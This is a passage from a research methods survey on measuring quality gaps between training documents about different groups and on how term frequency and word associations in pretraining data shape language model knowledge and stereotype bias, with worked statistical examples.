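The second step guards against choosing an analysis for its result. Three word lists, four quality measures and three sets of adjustments allow 36 different analyses, and a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the results can probably find a gap in at least one. The choice of measure alone can change the result a great deal. When Hemmatian and colleagues ran three sentiment tools on the same Reddit posts, the tools labelled 20%, 35% and 64% of the posts negative.

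### A worked example

Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 documents about group A and 1,000 about group B, all of them dating pages or news. A quality classifier passes 2% of dating pages and 30% of news, whichever group they mention.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dating pages | 800 | 200 |
| Dating pages that pass | 16 | 4 |
| News documents | 200 | 800 |
| News documents that pass | 60 | 240 |
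| All documents that pass | 76 (7.6%) | 244 (24.4%) |

The raw difference is −16.8 percentage points, yet the difference within each genre is zero.

Demographers have split differences in this way since the 1950s, using a method by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa that Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out. It divides the raw difference into two parts, each a sum over genres:

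genre mix = Σ (average of the two pass rates) × (A's share − B's share)

within genres = Σ (average of the two shares) × (A's pass rate − B's pass rate)

Here a share is the fraction of a group's documents that belong to the genre. Dating pages contribute 2% × (0.8 − 0.2), or +1.2 points, to the first part, and news contributes 30% × (0.2 − 0.8), or −18 points. These sum to −16.8 points, which is the whole raw difference, so the second part is zero. The calculation uses only the counts in the table, so others can check the split even if a team can't republish its documents.

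### Standardisation

The second part is one version of the adjusted difference. The general formula is

adjusted difference = Σₖ wₖ × (Q_Ak − Q_Bk)

where k stands for a cell, such as news in English, Q_Ak and Q_Bk are the two groups' average quality in that cell, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. Statisticians call this standardisation, because it gives both groups the same mix of cells.

The weights matter when the gap varies between cells. If only 24% of the news about group A passed and everything else stayed the same, the gap would be zero for dating pages and −6 points for news.

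| Source of the weights | Weight on dating pages | Weight on news | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's documents | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Both groups together | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Group B's documents | 0.2 | 0.8 | −4.8 |

All three results are correct, but a researcher who chose among them after seeing the table could make the gap four times as large. If the researcher also publishes the gap for each cell, readers can apply other weights.

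Standardisation fails when the groups don't overlap. If the corpus has 300 poems about group A and none about group B, Q_B for poetry can't be calculated. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, uses the two groups' pooled mix as weights, and notes that using one group's mix may ease the overlap requirement. With group B's mix, poetry would get a weight of zero, so the result would leave out the poems about group A.

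A cell with three documents about a group can only have a pass rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so its gap is mostly noise. Merging similar genres makes cells less sparse, but it also makes the comparison less exact.

### Regression with host effects

Cells multiply quickly once the source site is one of the features. A regression can estimate the adjusted difference without filling every combination:

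Q = β × M + γ × X + α_host + error

M is 1 if the document mentions group A and 0 if it mentions group B. X stands for features such as genre, language and length, and γ for their effects. Each host has its own constant, α_host, which accounts for everything its pages have in common. The estimate of β is the adjusted difference.

Without the features in X, β is a weighted average of the gaps within hosts. A host with *a* documents about group A and *b* about group B gets a weight proportional to *a* × *b* / (*a* + *b*). A newspaper with 50 of each has a weight of 25, a site with 99 and 1 has a weight of about 1, and a site with 100 and none has a weight of zero. β therefore mainly reflects sites that often write about both groups. These may be large news sites, even if most documents about group A are elsewhere.

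A regression is more likely than a table of cells to hide a lack of overlap. If every document about group A has more than 2,000 words and every one about group B has fewer than 500, a table by length would have no cell containing both. A regression would still estimate a difference between the groups, because it assumes that the effect of length follows a straight line across the gap. The model above also assumes that this difference is the same in every genre. Fitting a separate regression for each group removes that assumption. For a pass-or-fail outcome and categorical features, Oaxaca and Sierminska show that separate linear regressions can reproduce Kitagawa's split exactly.

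### Matching

Matching makes the comparison easier to inspect. For each document about Uyghurs, the researcher looks for one about Tibetans with the same host, genre, language and year, and a similar length. The adjusted difference is the average difference in quality within the pairs.

Strict matching criteria may leave most documents without a match. If only 140 of 1,000 documents about Uyghurs are matched, the result describes only those 140. Looser criteria keep more documents but allow the paired documents to differ more in genre or length. Both are worth trying, with the number of pairs reported each time.

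Researchers can also match on the text itself. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) describes ways to do this, including one that combines a topic model with a propensity score, which here would be the estimated probability that a document mentions the group. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) warns that matching on a score estimated from text is biased in general, because valid matching requires the true probability. In this comparison, the text also contains the group's name, so a model can predict the mention almost perfectly, and no document about Tibetans will have a score close to that of a document about Uyghurs. Removing the names first helps, but words like "Lhasa" or "Xinjiang" would still reveal the group.

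Matching on the full text can also remove the difference under study. If the method pairs badly written pages with each other, quality can't differ much within pairs. Matching on topic words and ignoring spelling, grammar and layout reduces this risk. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of these methods, points out that text has an advantage over most data because people can read it and judge whether the adjustment makes sense. Reading 50 pairs would soon show whether the matched documents are alike.

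### Which difference answers which question

| Question | Number to report |
|---|---|
| What quality of text about each group does a model train on? | Raw difference in the final training corpus |
| How much of the text about each group does a filter remove? | Raw pass rates before filtering |
| Do mentions of the group go with lower quality in otherwise similar documents? | Adjusted difference |
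| How much of the gap comes from where and how people write about the group? | Raw difference minus adjusted difference |
| Does the classifier respond to the name itself? | Name-swap test |

In the first worked example, the adjusted difference of zero means that the classifier treats the two groups' dating pages alike and their news pages alike. The filter still affects how the groups appear in the corpus. After filtering, 76 documents about group A and 244 about group B remain, and dating pages make up 21% of the group A documents but only 2% of the group B documents.

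Whether to adjust for genre therefore depends partly on what the researcher considers part of the problem. Jackson discusses the same choice in medicine, and calls a feature "allowable" if differences that come from it don't count towards a disparity. The paper's example is uncontrolled high blood pressure among Black and white Americans. Black patients are younger on average, and blood pressure is harder to control at older ages, so leaving age out of the adjustment could hide an unfair gap. Black patients also have more chronic illness when they first see a doctor, partly because they have had less access to care. Adjusting for chronic illness would remove some of the unfairness the researcher wants to measure.

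Adjusting for language is often justified in a study of documents, because a classifier trained on English scores other languages unreliably. Whether to adjust for genre is harder to decide, because genre can be part of how the web represents a group. A study of representation should not adjust for genre, but a study of whether journalists write worse about the group should. Reporting the difference before adjustment, after adjusting for language, and after adjusting for language, genre and host lets readers see what each step changes.

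The comparison should not adjust for features that are part of quality. For example, if documents about one group have more spelling mistakes, adjusting for the number of mistakes would hide that difference.

Even after adjusting for every measured variable, a difference in quality doesn't prove that mentioning a group causes lower quality. Writers with little time or training may be more likely to write about some groups, and a corpus rarely includes information about who wrote each document.

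### How many documents are enough

Suppose that 19% of the code files that don't mention a group are vulnerable, compared with 27.2% of those that do. A study should usually have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (its power) while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no difference. For independent files, Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the number needed per group as

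n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With these rates, n is about 410.

Files from one repository usually have the same authors and habits, so the second file adds less information than the first. The number of files has to rise by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

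where m is the number of files from each repository and the ICC is the share of the variation that lies between repositories. The design effect is 1 when the ICC is 0, and m when the ICC is 1, because m files then tell the researcher no more than one. The ICC for flaws in code is unknown. An ICC of 0.5, close to what *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* found for the quality scores of web pages, gives these numbers per group:

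| Files per repository | Design effect | Files needed | Repositories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 410 | 410 |
| 5 | 3 | 1,230 | 246 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 10,500 | 210 |

Taking more files from each repository soon stops helping, because even with thousands of files from each, the study would need about 205 repositories per group. The study also needs more files if some repositories contribute many more than others. If repositories contribute five files on average, with a standard deviation of five, the design effect rises from 3 to 5.5 under a formula in Rutterford and colleagues, and the study needs about 2,260 files per group. Setting a maximum number of files per repository limits this increase.

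These numbers also hold only if the vulnerability labels are correct. At the error rates Firouzi and Ghafari measured for CodeQL, the scanner would flag about 15% of the comparison files and 17% of the files that mention the group. Detecting that smaller gap would take nearly 6,000 independent files per group.

The design effect above applies when each repository or host contributes documents about only one of the groups. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, derived a more general formula for multicentre medical studies. In their example with ten centres and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect was 4.28 when each centre had patients from only one group, but 0.91 when every centre had a similar mix. If all centres have exactly the same mix, the design effect is 1 − ICC. With an ICC of 0.5, comparing documents within hosts could therefore halve the number of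 documents needed. This benefit requires an analysis that accounts for the hosts. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* calculates that with an ICC of 0.25, leaving the centres out of the analysis would cut a trial's power from 80% to about 68%.

The margin of error also has to account for the clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that treated the questions as independent. A simple, cautious alternative to correcting the standard error is to average the scores within each cluster and analyse the averages. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when people disclose mental health problems, averaged its scores by symptom, which left 42 averages to analyse.

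Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether a study needs a correction for clusters depends on its design, such as how the researcher drew the sample. A random sample of single documents can describe the corpus it came from with an ordinary margin of error. A researcher who chose hosts first and then took several pages from each needs the correction. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the correction can still fail when there are few clusters, so a margin of error for a group that appears on only a dozen hosts deserves little trust.

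Duplicates are the extreme case of clustering, and grouping documents by host doesn't account for copies on different hosts, such as an agency report that many newspapers print. A study of how people write should keep one copy of each document, but a study of the text a model is trained on should keep every copy that remains in the training corpus.

### Correcting scores with a hand-labelled sample

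Automatic labels can bias a comparison even when they are highly accurate. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The labelling errors were related to the features under study, so a larger sample would not have removed the resulting bias.

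The solution is to have people label a random sample and measure how far the automatic labels are off. The simplest version comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023):

corrected rate = automatic rate in all files + (hand-labelled rate − automatic rate) in the checked sample

Suppose a scanner checks 20,000 files for each group and reviewers check 300 of them. Suppose also that the scanner's rate is the same in the reviewed sample as in all the files.

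| | Files that mention the group | Comparison files |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the scanner | 12% | 11% |
| Vulnerable according to reviewers | 20% | 14% |
| Correction | +8 points | +3 points |
| Corrected rate | 20% | 14% |

The scanner's gap of 1 point becomes 6. The margin of error depends on how often the scanner and the reviewers disagree. If they disagree on 18% of the first group's files and 15% of the second's, the margin is about 6.5 points, so even a gap of 6 could be due to chance. The reviewers' labels alone would give a margin of 6.0, so adding the 40,000 scans makes the estimate slightly less precise. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the automatic labels less weight when they are poor. Here the best weight is about 0.4, and the margin falls to 5.6. Halving that margin would take about four times as many reviewers' labels.

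With Egami and colleagues' method, reviewers can check flagged files more often than others instead of drawing a simple random sample, as long as every file has a known, nonzero chance of being selected and the calculation weights the checked files accordingly. That chance can't depend on which files a reviewer finds convenient to read.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In Hemmatian and colleagues' final check of 700 Reddit comments, 3.3% counted as irrelevant if one rater's approval was enough, but 6.1% if both had to approve. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) propose having an expert check a random part of the reviewers' sample. The expert can check disagreements more often but must also check some cases where the reviewers agree. In the paper's experiments, this method cut the error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels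 alone, as long as the reviewers' labels contained useful information.

### Testing many groups

A study of 20 groups will often find a gap by chance. If none of the groups differs from the rest and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one group shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing each group on four quality measures raises that chance further.

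The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each group's result needs a p-value below 0.25%. In the code example, this raises the required sample from about 410 to 780 independent files per group.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the study's findings. The researcher sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. The last p-value to fall below its limit counts as a finding, along with all those before it. The procedure suits a first survey of many groups, but a study of one group named in advance needs neither correction.

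### Placebo terms

A placebo term is a word that should be unrelated to quality once the comparison has adjusted for site, genre and language. For "Uyghur", the placebos could be names of rivers, minerals or small towns that occur about as often and in a similar mix of genres. The researcher runs the same full analysis on "Uyghur" and on each placebo, comparing documents that contain the term with similar documents that don't.

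Comparing documents that mention Uyghurs with documents that mention 20 other ethnic groups shows whether the Uyghur result is unusual for an ethnic group. Placebo terms show how large a gap the method produces when the term doesn't name a group. Suppose documents that mention Uyghurs score 3 points lower after adjustment, and the adjusted differences for 99 placebo terms range from −5 to +4. If three placebo differences are at least as far from zero as −3, the p-value is (3 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 4%. With only 19 placebo terms, the smallest possible p-value would be 5%, so a convincing test needs many more.

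The placebo results should also average about zero. If they average −2, the method has a fault that affects rare words in general. Perhaps documents that contain rare words are longer, or the classifier gives unfamiliar words low scores. Most of the 3-point gap for Uyghurs would then come from this fault, which the researcher should find before reporting any result.

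## How does the frequency of a term in training data affect a model?

A model may give worse answers about a group because its training data rarely mentions the group, even if every document that mentions it is excellent. Frequency is easier to measure than quality, and there is much more evidence about its effects.

### Numbers and arithmetic

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appear in The Pile. They then gave simple arithmetic problems to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile.

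The model had to multiply or add pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50. For each first number, Razeghi and colleagues calculated the model's average accuracy. They then subtracted the average for the rarest 10% of numbers from the average for the most common 10%. These are the results when the prompt included two worked examples:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap between common and rare numbers (percentage points) |
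|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 |

Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in The Pile, the model's training data, so if the model had learned a general method for multiplication, it should have done about equally well with rare and common numbers. The gap did vanish on one easy task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

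Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Common numbers may be easier to calculate with; for example, 10 and 20 appear often in text and are easy to multiply by. But the result suggests that frequency could matter for skills as well as facts.

### Facts and relevant documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied factual questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They used entity linking to find the relevant documents, which for this question are those that mention both Dante and Florence. For the largest version of BLOOM, accuracy on trivia questions rose from 25% with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% with about 10,000.

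That is roughly 10 percentage points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in the number of documents. If that rate holds, going from 1,000 documents to 10,000 adds 10 points, but the next 9,000 documents add only about 3. This is why researchers usually compare accuracy with the logarithm of the number of documents.

Counting documents that mention the term in the question, or those that mention the answer, predicted accuracy less well than counting documents that mention both. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, neither of the separate counts correlated with accuracy. The total number of documents that mention Uyghurs may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a model can answer a particular question about them.

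The counts are also rough. In a manual check of 300 relevant documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some useful information, and the rest contained none.

On a second set of questions, Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models did too when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder for reasons other than rarity.

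### What later work changed

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. Later studies suggest that models can make up for rarity with fewer parameters than that, and that they store many rare facts they fail to recall.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 open models, they fitted the formula

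quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is the function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The coefficients imply that a model about twice as large can make up for a topic that is ten times as rare. Together, size and topic explained 60% of the variation in quality, and size alone explained 42%.

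Large models still scored much higher on topics with many published works than on topics with few. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study with a known size, scored 0.90 on climate change (about 1.2 million works) and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works). Some small models filled gaps with common material. For example, Qwen3 8B listed a first author named Smith in all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so S is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears there.

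In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, separately, whether they could recall them. To test storage, they gave a model the text that comes before a fact and asked it to supply the fact. To test recall, they asked four differently worded questions without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first.

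Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the difference in recall often exceeded 25 points. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. All the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers often include in training data, so storage may be worse for facts about a group that appear only on obscure sites.

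Frequency also predicts averages much better than it predicts individual answers. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) measured how much a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's preference for correct answers changed over most of its training. Low frequency of the answer was the best predictor of this change, but it explained only about 2% of the variation.

### Predicting the next word

The training objective gives rare words little weight. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) found that the 2,500 most common words make up about 75% of web text and account for almost the same share of a model's total loss. Better predictions of common words can therefore reduce the loss much more than better predictions of a rarely mentioned group's name.

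A larger vocabulary can make this worse. When Kim increased a small model's vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 distinct tokens, its overall predictions improved. But its average loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4, so the typical probability it gave them fell by almost 90%.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested how much of a model's predictions simple statistics can explain. They used more than 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and over 110,000 words in sentences from the web. For each word, they predicted the logarithm of the probability that a model gave it from three measures:

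- **Word frequency:** how common the word is in the training data.
- **5-gram probability:** how often the word follows the previous four words in the training data.
- **Similarity:** how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it.

Early in training, when models rely most on word frequency, the three measures explained up to 98% of the variation. The share then fell as models learned more complex patterns, especially in larger models, but after the first few steps of training it never dropped below half. Even late in training, models gave common words higher probabilities than the 5-gram counts alone would predict.

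This result can't be applied directly to most group names. Michaelov and colleagues used only sentences with no capital letters after the first word, so the models never had to predict words such as "Uyghur" and "Muslim". The largest model also had only 12 billion parameters.

### From word counts to test scores

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared the words in a training corpus with the words in a benchmark. Their measure is

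cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark and P(w) is its share of the corpus. A lower value means a closer match. Suppose "Uyghur" makes up 1% of the words in a test about Uyghurs. If it is one word in 10,000 in the corpus, it adds 0.13 to the total, and if it is one in a million, it adds 0.20.

Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText. Corpora that matched the benchmarks more closely produced higher scores on all ten. These corpora also differ in genre and filtering, so they ran a second experiment within DCLM. They kept between 20% and 100% of its documents, starting by dropping the worst matches to seven benchmarks on science and everyday reasoning. They trained each model on the same number of tokens.

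Accuracy on those seven benchmarks rose almost linearly as the match improved (a correlation of −0.997 over five levels of filtering). Four other benchmarks showed no such trend. But selecting documents by their words also selects for topic and genre, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of word frequency.

A study of verb tense used a narrower test. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave OLMo 2 models the words "In [year] there" and recorded the first year for which the model preferred "is", "are" or "will" to "was" or "were". They calculated the same turning point from counts in samples of the training data, which came in two stages:

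| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, one billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, seven billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of years and verbs in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

Both the models and the counts moved to later years in the second stage, which is good evidence that the data shaped the models' choice of tense. But when the researchers asked the models directly for the current year, the average answers ranged from 2011 to 2016, while the most frequent year in the pretraining data was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. The answers settled on 2023 only after fine-tuning. Training data that predicts one behaviour well can therefore be a poor predictor of a closely related one.

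### Where co-occurrence falls short

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on transcripts that record conversations with children and describe what is happening around the speakers. Each word had one token for descriptions and another for speech, so a model had to learn that "book" in a description and "book" in speech were connected.

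The researchers measured how much better the model predicted the spoken word "book" when a description mentioned a book than when it mentioned something else. They did this for 100 nouns and compared the results with how often each noun's two tokens appeared near each other in the training data.

Early in training, co-occurrence became a better predictor of which words a model had connected, but it then became a worse one even as the connections kept getting stronger. Common words reaching a ceiling while rarer ones catch up could explain part of this decline. But switching off certain parts of the network weakened the models' predictions much more than switching off random parts, so the models had also learned a mechanism for using the description.

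The frequency of alternatives also affects a model. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on verbs that people use in two patterns, such as "explain the rule to her" and the odder "explain her the rule". Tripling the frequency of the usual pattern had an effect of +0.73 on the study's scale, compared with −0.29 for tripling the unusual one. If only the amount of change in frequency mattered, the two effects would have been about the same size.

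### How to run a frequency study

A study of how frequency affects answers about groups could use five steps:

1. **Count.** Write questions with short answers about each group, then count the training documents that contain both the subject of the question and the answer.
2. **Bin.** Sort the questions into ranges such as 10 to 100 documents and 100 to 1,000, and calculate the accuracy in each. Kandpal and colleagues left out ranges with fewer than 500 questions.
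3. **Control for difficulty.** Ask people the same questions with reference texts, and give the model a passage that contains the answer. If the model still does worse on one group with the passage, missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
4. **Compare checkpoints.** Check whether accuracy on a question rises after the model has trained on documents relevant to it.
5. **Retrain.** Add or remove relevant documents, repeat the training, and compare the two models.

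When a developer keeps its training data private, counts from an open corpus can be a rough substitute for counts from that data. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the counts of relevant documents in The Pile, C4, OpenWebText and the English part of ROOTS. But the ranking of facts about Uyghurs or Tibetans could be quite different in a corpus with much more Chinese text.

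The first four steps can only establish a correlation, which a confound could explain. For instance, well-known facts may also appear in better-written documents.

Retraining a model without certain documents can test whether those documents cause differences in accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model on C4 twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus, but barely changed on those with few, which both models usually got wrong. However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall.

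Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made smaller changes. They took early checkpoints of OLMo 2, replaced some documents in the next stretch of training data, and retrained on only that stretch. They then tested the model on facts it had originally learned during that stretch, such as a country's capital.

| Documents replaced | Share of the data | Effect on learning these facts |
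|---|---|---|
| Those that mention both terms, such as "Paris" and "France" | 0.5–4.7% | Partly suppressed |
| Those that mention either term | 17.3–43.7% | Completely suppressed |

After the first change, accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. Documents that mention only one of the terms may therefore help a model learn how the terms are related, although earlier training data could also explain the remaining accuracy. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case. Moving relevant documents earlier in training also made the model learn the facts sooner.

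Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version five times because repeating the training on the same data gave slightly different results. A study of groups would need similar repeats, or it could mistake random variation for an effect of the data.

### Rare or badly described?

Rarity and poor documents can both lead to worse answers about a group, but they should lead to different kinds of mistakes:

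| | Good documents | Poor documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Common group** | Mostly accurate answers | Fluent answers that repeat errors in the documents |
| **Rare group** | Missing facts and invented details, but few repeated errors | Missing facts, invented details and some repeated errors |

These are predictions from the evidence above. None of the experiments varied the number of documents about a group separately from their quality.

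A researcher can search the training data for the model's wrong answers. If a false claim about a group appears there many times, the model likely learned it from poor documents. If the claim never appears, the model probably made it up, as expected when the data rarely mentions the group. Researchers can also compare a small and a large model trained on the same data. The larger one should recall more facts about a rarely mentioned group, but it may also repeat common errors more reliably.

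Comparisons of scores can also account for frequency. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions about group B and 40% of those about group A. Typical questions about B have 10,000 relevant documents and those about A have 1,000. If accuracy rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in relevant documents, frequency accounts for 10 of the 20 points between the groups. The other 10 could come from document quality, question difficulty or something else. If the questions about A had only 100 relevant documents each, frequency could explain the whole gap.

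The two explanations can also be linked, because a quality filter can make a group rare by removing the badly written documents about it.

Retraining a model could separate the effect of how often a group is mentioned from the effect of document quality. Researchers could invent four ethnic groups and write 20 documents each about two of them and 2,000 each about the other two. In each pair, one group would have accurate, well-written documents and the other would have documents full of errors. The researchers could then train a model on all the documents and ask it the same questions about each group. Because the groups don't exist, no other documents could affect the answers. This would test factual knowledge, but not the attitudes a model might learn from the words around a group's name. Researchers often measure those word associations with pointwise mutual information (PMI).

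## Do the words around a group's name predict how a model treats the group?

The words near a group's name in the training data help predict which stereotypes a model shows, but they predict some of its other associations poorly. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with UnifiedQA and found matching biases for two ethnicities, which is too few to measure a correlation. A more recent study used thousands of sentences.

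### Measuring the association

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares word associations in training data with the preferences of OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, two models with about a billion parameters each. The preferences were measured on sentence pairs from two benchmarks, StereoSet (2,106 pairs) and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs (1,677). One example is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A model's preference is the sentence to which it gives the higher probability, after an adjustment for length.

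For each pair, they calculated the PMI between the word that the sentences share, here "Italy", and each of the words that differ:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [(c₄₀(u, v) + 1) × M / ((c(u) + 1) × (c(v) + 1))]

M is the number of words in the sampled corpus, and c(u) and c(v) are the numbers of times u and v occur in it. c₄₀(u, v) is the number of times u occurs within 40 words of v. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

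Suppose a sample of one billion words contains "Italy" 100,000 times. These counts are invented:

| Word | Occurrences | Times "Italy" occurs near it | PMI with "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 20,000 | 319 | log₂ 160 = 7.3 |
| diligent | 5,000 | 39 | log₂ 80 = 6.3 |

The difference of 1 means that "lazy" is twice as strongly associated with "Italy" as "diligent" is. "Lazy" appears near "Italy" eight times as often, but it is also four times as common overall. With this formula, unrelated words have a PMI of about 6.3 rather than zero, because there are 80 places near "Italy" where the other word could appear. "Diligent" therefore occurs near "Italy" about as often as chance would predict. Subtracting one PMI from the other cancels the 6.3 offset.

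PMI is unreliable for rare names. If a name occurs only 1,000 times in the same sample, "lazy" would appear near it an average of 1.6 times by chance, and "diligent" 0.4 times. If neither word appears near the name, the difference is −2 because "lazy" is more common. One sentence with "lazy" near the name would change it to −1. A study of a rarely mentioned group would therefore need a very large sample.

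Yahia and colleagues then tested whether the model tended to prefer the stereotype in pairs with a stronger stereotyped association in the corpus. They used a partial rank correlation, which converts all values to ranks and removes whatever the control variables can predict. They controlled for the frequency of the shared words, the sum and difference of the frequencies of the differing words, and the difference in sentence length.

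### When the correlation appears

The correlation was not positive at the start of training, but from step 2,000 it was positive and consistently significant for both models and both benchmarks. Step 2,000 is 0.1% of the way through pretraining for OLMo 2 1B and 1.4% for Pythia 1B. For OLMo 2 1B, the correlation rose sharply early in pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, even during post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. When the researchers separated the pairs by type, such as race or religion, most types had a positive correlation in both models.

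OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotype in 47.7% of CrowS-Pairs at step 2,000 and in 59.7% at the end of pretraining. Associations in the corpus therefore helped to predict which stereotypes the model preferred even when it did not yet prefer stereotypes on average.

The size of the correlation is less clear, because the paper plots the values without printing them. With about 2,000 pairs, even a correlation of 0.05 would be statistically significant while explaining less than 1% of the variation. The appendix prints correlations of 0.80 to 0.96, but these measure how closely a model's bias score rises with its general language ability during training and don't involve the corpus counts.

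The counts also cover only part of the training data. The counts for OLMo 2 come from a sample of its DCLM web pages, and those for Pythia come from about the first 21 billion of its 300 billion training tokens. The benchmarks have weaknesses too. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) cites a review that judged only 3% of the original CrowS-Pairs examples admissible, though Yahia and colleagues used a later version with some pairs revised.

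### Changing the training data

If nearby words shape a model's preferences, changing the data should change them. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models from DataDecide, a public collection of models trained on different mixes of data. All 25 have about one billion parameters and differ only in their training data. These are some of the bias scores, meaning the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype:

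| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC, a mix of web text | 56.05 | 61.68 |
| Top 10% of Falcon+CC by a DCLM classifier | 59.75 | 63.68 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15 | 61.92 |
| Top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by a DCLM classifier | 57.30 | 62.92 |
| Top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 55.40 | 60.30 |
| Top 3% of DCLM-Baseline by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 52.00 | 59.97 |

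Filtering with the DCLM classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for Falcon+CC but lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM-Baseline, possibly because DCLM-Baseline had already passed a filter of this kind and its remaining pages were similar. Chance could also explain the difference. Yahia and colleagues tested ten copies of a smaller Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. The copies' CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, so a new seed alone could change the score by almost four points.

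The FineWeb-Edu classifier had a larger and more consistent effect. Keeping only the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.15 points, to the lowest of all 25 models, and the StereoSet score fell as well. But this filter also changes the mix of topics and genres, so the result doesn't show that better writing about groups makes a model less biased.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) retrained models on the last 7% or 21% of their training data after changing most of the masculine pronouns in it to feminine ones. This reduced bias on a benchmark chosen to measure it. Because the documents were otherwise the same, the experiment is much stronger evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be. However, the change made "she" more common overall as well as near particular words, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of frequency from the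 effect of association.

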